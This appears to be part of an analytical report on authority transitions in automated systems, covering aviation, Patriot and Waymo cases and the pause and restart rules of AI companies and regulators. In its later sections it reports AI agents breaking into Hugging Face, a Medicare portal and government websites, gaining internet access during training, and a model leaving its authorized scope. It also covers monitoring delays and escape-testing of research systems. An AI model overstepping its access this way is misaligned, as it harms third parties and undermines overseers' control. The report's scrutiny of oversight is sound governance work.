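AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the cockpit also had no direct display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall. FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash* quotes the BEA's view that startle and a lack of training in handling the aircraft at high altitude help explain the excessive control inputs.

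An earlier transition had a less obvious effect. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight computers also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". The pilot could now stall the aircraft, because the computers prevent the pilot from raising the wings to a stalling angle in normal law but not in alternate law. The left-seat pilot read the name of the new mode aloud. The BEA thinks his colleague may not have grasped what it meant, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

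A better message would have named the effect instead of the mode, for example "stall protection lost". This might have helped, though the crew never responded aloud to repeated "stall" warnings. A clearer handover alone would probably have changed little. Consistent with this, the BEA made 41 safety recommendations on subjects that included training, cockpit design, flight simulators and the captain's relief.

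### Misunderstood effect: the Patriot shootdown

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects and destroys incoming missiles and aircraft. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must respond before it fires, and an automatic mode, in which it can fire without their input.

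People often attribute this accident to a misunderstood order. In that account, a commander who meant to prepare for a decision told the crew to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so the order removed the last obstacle to firing. If accurate, this would be an almost perfect example of an ambiguous transition, because making the launchers ready is harmless in one mode and lethal in the other.

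The public evidence that the Patriot shootdowns happened in automatic mode is weak. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) states only that they were "believed" to have done so. By contrast, AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes an operator firing two missiles at a Navy jet after the system misidentified it. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings.

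The published summary leaves the main question open. As NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports, both batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, and the staff there had to act quickly. Soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, but the summary doesn't specify which ones or explain the misidentification. The two versions would call for different remedies:

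| | If "ready" was enough to fire | If an operator chose to fire |
|---|---|---|
| State before | automatic mode, launchers held back | crew must authorize each launch |
| Trigger | order to make the launchers ready | the operator's command to fire |
| Who seemed to have the final decision | the crew | the operator |
| Who had it in practice | the system | the operator |
| Missing from the row | the effect of "ready" in automatic mode | reliable evidence about the target |
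| Main remedy | refuse "ready" in automatic mode unless someone also authorizes firing | better identification of aircraft |

In both versions, the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how a Patriot made the same error with a British Tornado, shooting it down and killing its two crew members. In a third incident, a US jet fired on a Patriot radar. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a witness who saw crews receive false reports of incoming missiles. Some of these reports corresponded to friendly aircraft and others to nothing.

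Requiring a human decision would have given the crew a chance to catch the mistake, but little time to do so. The MIT presentation lists a flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven minutes for another. Crews could query the aircraft's identification equipment and, if the answer was unknown, check its flight history. If those sources were missing or wrong, the crew might have approved the error.

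Commanders afterwards banned crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The ban would make sense whether "ready" or an operator had fired the missiles, so it doesn't settle which version is true.

### Overloaded authorizer: Waymo in the blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that a car waits until it receives an answer.

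This rule is reasonable for one car at one broken light, but in a blackout hundreds of cars can request approval at once. According to Waymo, requests began to rise well above normal levels at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55. The cars could not continue without approval, and the remote workers responsible for giving it could not keep up.

Such a queue can grow quickly even if the overload is modest. Waymo has not published its staffing, so the numbers in this example are invented. Ten workers who each answer a request in 30 seconds can handle 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and a new request takes nearly 14 minutes to reach a worker. In reality, the stationary cars would also hold up other traffic, which might lead to more requests for help.

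Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times during those 11 hours, for a total of at least 53 hours. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and Waymo or others had to retrieve it manually after the rest. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

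*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, shows the effects on emergency services most clearly. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline to have the car moved was left on hold. Dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on 31 calls to the hotline, mostly on hold. In January, a Waymo representative had told the regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

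Suspending the taxi service did not clear the streets, and most reports of problems came afterward, between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new rides and returned cars to their depots faster, but a car already waiting at a junction still needed an answer or someone to move it. A city official who heard "service suspended" at 5:55 might reasonably have expected the obstructions to end soon.

A better table would have had two more rows. For a single car, an unanswered request should lead to a fallback after a fixed time, such as pulling into the nearest safe space. The car couldn't always do this on a crowded street, and crossing a busy junction without approval could be worse than blocking it. For the whole fleet, a growing queue should trigger a restriction before most of the cars are stuck. In the invented example, an alert set at 20 waiting requests would go off after four minutes,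 while new requests still reached a worker in about a minute. A named manager could then keep other cars out of the area.

Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in such requests. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. Marking an area this way effectively expands the cars' authority when conditions are unusual. The expansion may well be justified, given the thousands of dark signals the cars had crossed, but it needs a guard and a responsible party like any other promotion.

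Staffing still matters because even a well-timed restriction leaves cars on the road that need help. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized for the disruption but declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when it would increase capacity, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the delay came from too few workers and how much from cars that requested help too often. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, concluded that regulators should set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

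The backlog doesn't explain every obstruction. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, more than two hours before the requests began to pile up.

### The hindsight objection

Almost any accident can look like a transition failure in hindsight. Something always changed shortly before the harm, and an analyst who knows the outcome can write a transition rule for that change that would have prevented the harm. For a burst tyre, the rule could be that the car must slow down before the tyre fails. Such a rule explains nothing unless somebody could have known when to apply it. It also seems to have no drawbacks, because nobody counts the uneventful journeys it would have interrupted.

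A case withstands this objection only if someone could have written the missing row with the information available before the accident, and the row would probably have prevented the harm without other major improvements.

| Accident | Could someone have written the row in advance? | Would it probably have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 140 | yes, and Airbus had | yes |
| Cruise | yes, though the exact event was unusual | yes, the dragging but not the first impact |
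| Air France 447 | yes, pilots already had rules for announcing a change of control | probably not |
| Patriot | yes, if the story about the "ready" order is true | unknown |
| Waymo | yes, at least for a growing queue | partly |

Of the accidents in this section, China Airlines 140 supports the conclusion least vulnerable to hindsight. Airbus had issued the modification before the accident, and an appendix to the commission's report covers earlier incidents and the measures that followed them. Unlike an explanation based on one pilot's mistake, the case for the modification also doesn't depend on guessing what the pilots were thinking. It would disconnect the autopilot whichever pilot had engaged it, even if neither understood the mode.

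The hindsight objection applies only partly to the Cruise case. A designer could have required a car to stay still when it has lost track of someone nearby, without foreseeing this particular accident. Hardly anyone would have predicted that another driver would throw a pedestrian under the car and that the software would then classify the collision as a side impact. The proposed guard does rely on hindsight in one respect, because nobody has published how often it would stop cars unnecessarily. A company could find out by running the rule on recordings of past journeys.

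An incident on 8 June 2025 had already shown that Waymo's staff could fall behind in an emergency, although it involved the company's hotline rather than the queue of requests from cars. During an activation of the city's emergency centre that day, dispatchers had to call the hotline five times, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. It is less clear how much harm an earlier restriction would have prevented. The city acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout, and argues that preparing for the next emergency matters more than exact attribution.

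Air France 447 mostly fails the second test. The unannounced exchange of control is the most obvious transition error in the cockpit recording, but it is unlikely to have caused the accident because the aircraft had already stalled and neither pilot showed that he knew how to recover. A rule for announcing a change of control already existed, and restating it would not have helped a crew too overwhelmed to follow it. The loss of stall protection is a better candidate for a transition failure, although the BEA could only infer what the right-seat pilot understood about it.

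The Patriot case can't be judged until the US military publishes which mode the system was in and who gave which order. The version with the "ready" order is a useful warning to designers that a word that prepares an action in one state should never carry it out in another, but it is too uncertain to count as evidence that such a transition killed a pilot.

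## How AI companies and regulators restrict, pause and resume

AI companies also move their systems between authority states, though one decision may cover thousands of agents. A company can stop a training run, hold back a finished model or release it only to selected customers, and a government can sometimes order it to do so. Each decision needs the same fields as a row in the hospital's table. Some companies publish some of these fields in advance, in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, and 11 other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

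### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The current edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains who makes decisions under it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

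| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; AI that could sabotage high-stakes work; automated research | High: could make existing routes to severe harm worse. Critical: could open new routes |
| Who advises | internal experts, other staff and sometimes outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders |
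| Who decides | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who oversees or can overrule them | the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions | the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions |
| What follows | published risk reports; a compulsory delay in two situations that depend on competitors | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
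| What permits resumption | a strong safety argument, safety that matches competitors', or the loss of a lead over them | safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If restricting a system should be easier than expanding its authority, either should be able to stop a project alone, and both should have to agree before it continues.

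OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, evaluating the model further or adding protections. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in reviewing the company's determinations. A transition table with that wording would not make clear whether a transition was valid without the group's review.

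Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to define a trigger for something that has never happened. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To apply the second test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The company revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes doesn't cross the threshold, however much slower research would be without it.

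### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed the company not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards in time. An earlier text of the policy allowed some flexibility if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic could install immediately. The company would promptly reduce the risk in other ways until those safeguards were ready.

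Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

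A delay is now compulsory only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. Crossing a weapons threshold does not trigger a delay.

| Anthropic's position | Competitors' safety | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| clearly ahead | any | delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
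| not clearly ahead | strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument | delay as needed until Anthropic's risk reduction matches theirs |
| not clearly ahead | weak, or unknown | no compulsory delay |

The last row matters most, because companies rarely know much about one another's unreleased models. Both compulsory delays require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic may continue when that evidence is missing. Zabolotnii's gates instead block an action by default when a result is unknown.

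The first row's exit is also unusual, because the duty to delay can end without the model becoming any safer. Suppose Anthropic delays a model in March because it can't show that the risk is contained. If a competitor catches up in June, the duty ends. This is reasonable if the competitor's model already creates all the danger that Anthropic's would, but a second dangerous model can add to the risk. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 19%. The policy partly allows for this by requiring Anthropic to publish its comparison with competitors and get approval from the board and the trust if the comparison played a major role in its decision.

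In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The July text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the compulsory delays don't cover. This leaves the decision with the company but doesn't specify an event that would trigger a pause.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's framework has a clause that looks much more like a fixed trigger. Fortune (July 2026) reported that if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. In cybersecurity, a model can reach this level by independently finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. Read literally, the clause allows development to resume once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards and standards. The framework's general rule is stricter because it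 requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

The clause was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune quoted safety experts who thought OpenAI might already have passed its own limit. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did have them.

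In between, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company continued some training and evaluations of Astra that met the new requirements, while many other tasks remained paused as engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI was right to apply its strictest security rules before it was certain of Astra's level. Continuing some of the work was consistent with the halt clause only if OpenAI had by then specified adequate standards, and the clause leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

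A Critical rating doesn't rule out a release either. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. In practice, the rating led to a restricted authority state. Competition could loosen the restriction. When the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had left open the possibility of releasing a critical-risk model if another company had already released a similar one.

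### OpenAI's August pause

After the July incident, OpenAI imposed several pauses that differed in scope. It first paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and began on 28 August. The company said it slowed down because of the July incident and the early evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause only to the incident.

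The conditions for restarting should depend on the reason for the pause. After an incident, a company can look for the fault and fix it, but a more capable model calls for stronger safeguards even if nothing is broken. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour, meaning that models do what people intend and accept oversight, before starting its largest training run, but it didn't publish the standard that evidence had to meet.

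It did publish one rule that would fit in a transition table:

| Field | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | a highest-priority alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary |
| Guard | staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Who makes the transition | the safety, security and research teams on call |
| Operational effect | the teams pause the activity |

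The default is sound because uncertainty leads to a pause. The row would be stronger if it named one person, since each of the three teams might expect another to act. "Expected to pause" is also weaker than a rule that software enforces when the time expires.

Thirty minutes is a long time for an agent. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something concerning, and the teams then have another 30. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision. If all these times run to their limits, an agent that takes five actions a second could take

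5 × (1,800 + 1,800 + 35) = 18,175 actions

before it stops. Most alerts should take less time than this, but the calculation shows that a faster stop mechanism would hardly help. Slowing the agent down while the teams investigate would.

### The September pause

On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI paused again. The announced pause covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tools include web browsers and code environments.

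The sentence can be read in at least two ways. If "with tool-use" describes only inference, all training of these models has to stop. If it describes all three activities, training without tools can continue, such as training only on stored text. "Defined broadly" doesn't resolve this ambiguity, and it leaves unclear whether a calculator, for example, counts as a tool.

OpenAI later reported that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Unlike the list in the announcement, this one has no separate entry for evaluation and does not include tools. A list of the types of work that had stopped, like the one OpenAI must have used when it restarted its research systems in August, would have avoided this mismatch.

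Press accounts also disagree about what led to the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, so it must have begun on 20 September, and the NDTV date may be a misprint. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. If those incidents were the trigger, fixing the September fault would not be enough to justify resuming.

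OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. It announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

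Training also resumed in a more restricted state than before, much as the hospital's agent returns from Suspended to Advise. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. It will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those safeguards.

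### Which fields are public

In its third decision, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. In its own November account, OpenAI says more generally that it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

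| OpenAI decision | What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | What permits resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August training pause | stated | stated: the July incident and evidence about Astra | not public | partly stated: tighter security, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment |
| September pause | partly stated: the role of "tool-use" is unclear | stated, though press accounts differ | partly stated: general roles only | partly stated: tests and repairs, with no pass mark |
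| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | stated: the release | partly stated: more time needed to meet safety standards | partly stated: general roles only | partly stated: meeting those standards |

OpenAI is fairly open about what it stopped and why. Outsiders know much less about who made each decision and what evidence would have kept the pause in place. The company may have good reasons to keep security details private, but naming the role that approved a restart would not help an attacker.

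On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. It halted external cyber evaluations, which it later resumed, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its policy requires delays in two cases, neither of which covers a faulty test, so Anthropic made these stops under the freedom to pause that it had set out in April.

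### Notifying the people affected

A pause can protect people from further harm, but those already affected also need to know what happened. One of OpenAI's incidents involved access in June 2026 to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the government in September.

The months alone leave a wide range of possible delays:

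| Interval | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery | 32 days | 91 days |
| Discovery to notice | 1 day | 60 days |
| Access to notice | 63 days | 121 days |

Better monitoring would shorten the first interval but not the second. Shortening the second requires a deadline and a named person responsible for sending the notice. The combined delay matters to the portal's operator. If the operator kept access logs for 90 days, for example, a notice after 100 days would arrive too late to check them.

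The reporting deadline should start when a company has good evidence of unauthorized access, even if it is still investigating. A first notice could give the date, the system involved and a contact person, and a later one could explain the cause. US nuclear plants similarly notify the authorities soon after declaring an emergency, whether or not they understand it.

The Medicare case was one of many. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, published on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, adds that models gained unintended access to Australian government websites. It also reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized and admitted that the company had responded poorly.

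### What governments can order

| Rule | Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | people assigned to oversee the system | interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt | duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | request safety measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | designed for models on the EU market |
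| California's SB 53 | state attorney general | seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | contains no power to order a pause |
| White House accord | the companies that signed it | adopt internal controls and outside audits | voluntary |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". This wording allows for a distinction between withdrawing a robot's authority and physically stopping it. Organizations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them.

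The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't comply with such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply more readily to GPT-6.1 Astra than to the August and September pauses, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

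California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily a breach of California law.

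SB 53 also gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The definition of an incident is narrow: a loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so unauthorized access to a portal might not qualify. The 15-day report also goes to the state, not to the organization whose system an agent entered, although that organization needs it most urgently.

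President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help detect a bad decision, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so nobody can use it to make a company pause.

### Deployment certificates

A regulator that wants to stop an AI system needs a way to tell hospitals, insurers and other users that the system may no longer operate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for this purpose, comparable to an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Saparning argues that existing rules, including the EU AI Act, produce documents and audits but no single machine-readable statement that a particular system may perform a particular function in a particular place.

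Each certificate would list the permitted scope, any conditions, the policy version applied, an expiry date, a hash of the evidence and whether the certificate had been suspended or revoked. A serious incident, drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the law could lead to suspension or revocation. The hospital's firewalls could check the certificate before accepting a change from the agent.

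To receive a certificate, a system would need a minimum score on each of five measures, scored from 0 to 100: Risk, Alignment, Externality (its effects on third parties), Control and Auditability. As with Zabolotnii's gates, high scores on some measures would not make up for a low score on another. If the law required 90 for Control and 70 for everything else, a system that scored 80 for Control and 85 on the other four would fail, even though its average of 84 is well above the average requirement of 74.

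Saparning approves a system only if its scores are at or above the thresholds, but it defines Risk as the probability and severity of harm and Externality as the size of the effects on others. Taken literally, the rule would reject a system because its risk or its effects on others were too low. Whoever implements it has to reverse these two scales so that a higher score means less harm.

Deployment certificates would also have missed much of what went wrong in 2026, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during training and testing. Covering them would require a certificate for each hazardous training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moves in this direction by arguing that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases,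 and under its proposal it would assess its own evidence.

### Fixed triggers or discretion

The best argument for discretion is that the people who write a rule don't know what will go wrong. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models. It didn't monitor every training run and test that used tools. A fixed trigger based on the same assumptions would have relied on monitoring that didn't cover some of the work that needed it.

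Fixed triggers can also measure the wrong thing or use too many resources. Anthropic once had to evaluate its models every three months. It missed one deadline by three days to improve the tests, and later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one encouraged rushed work. In February 2026, it reported that ruling out that a model had reached one of its automated research thresholds had become difficult and more subjective than it would like. A hard limit on an unreliable measurement would cause false alarms, which are expensive when each one stops a large training run. Monitoring also takes computing power when it stops nothing, and OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

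In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy cites competition in defending the decision to drop the unilateral pause, and adds that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. The essay also points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making them seem firmer than they were.

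Critics think the commitment was meant to give the firmer impression. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so in the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on. For instance, an employee who joined because the company had promised to pause can't undo that choice.

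Discretion also leaves the decision to people who benefit from continuing. They may be honest and still give too much weight to a deadline or a competitor's release. If they commit only to pausing when they think it appropriate, outsiders can't distinguish a reasonable decision to continue from a failure to follow the policy. A fixed trigger at least lets outsiders see when the triggering event occurred without a pause.

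The pauses of 2026 give some support to both sides. Companies stopped valuable work without a legal order, which a strict sceptic of voluntary rules would not have predicted. But the main pauses came after incidents, and the company that caused each incident decided when to resume.

Much of the disagreement disappears if fixed rules set the minimum restrictions and people can use discretion only to add to them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works roughly this way. An unresolved alert leads to a pause, and staff can also stop work for reasons no monitor has detected. The rule should name the person who decides on a restart and require someone outside the project to check the evidence.

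A fixed rule is easy to weaken if the procedure for changing it is easy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy they apply, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A 90-day wait before any change that weakens the policy would give staff and regulators time to object, while changes that strengthen it could still take effect immediately. The wait would not remove competitive pressure. That would require a minimum standard that binds all competing companies and that someone other than the companies can enforce.
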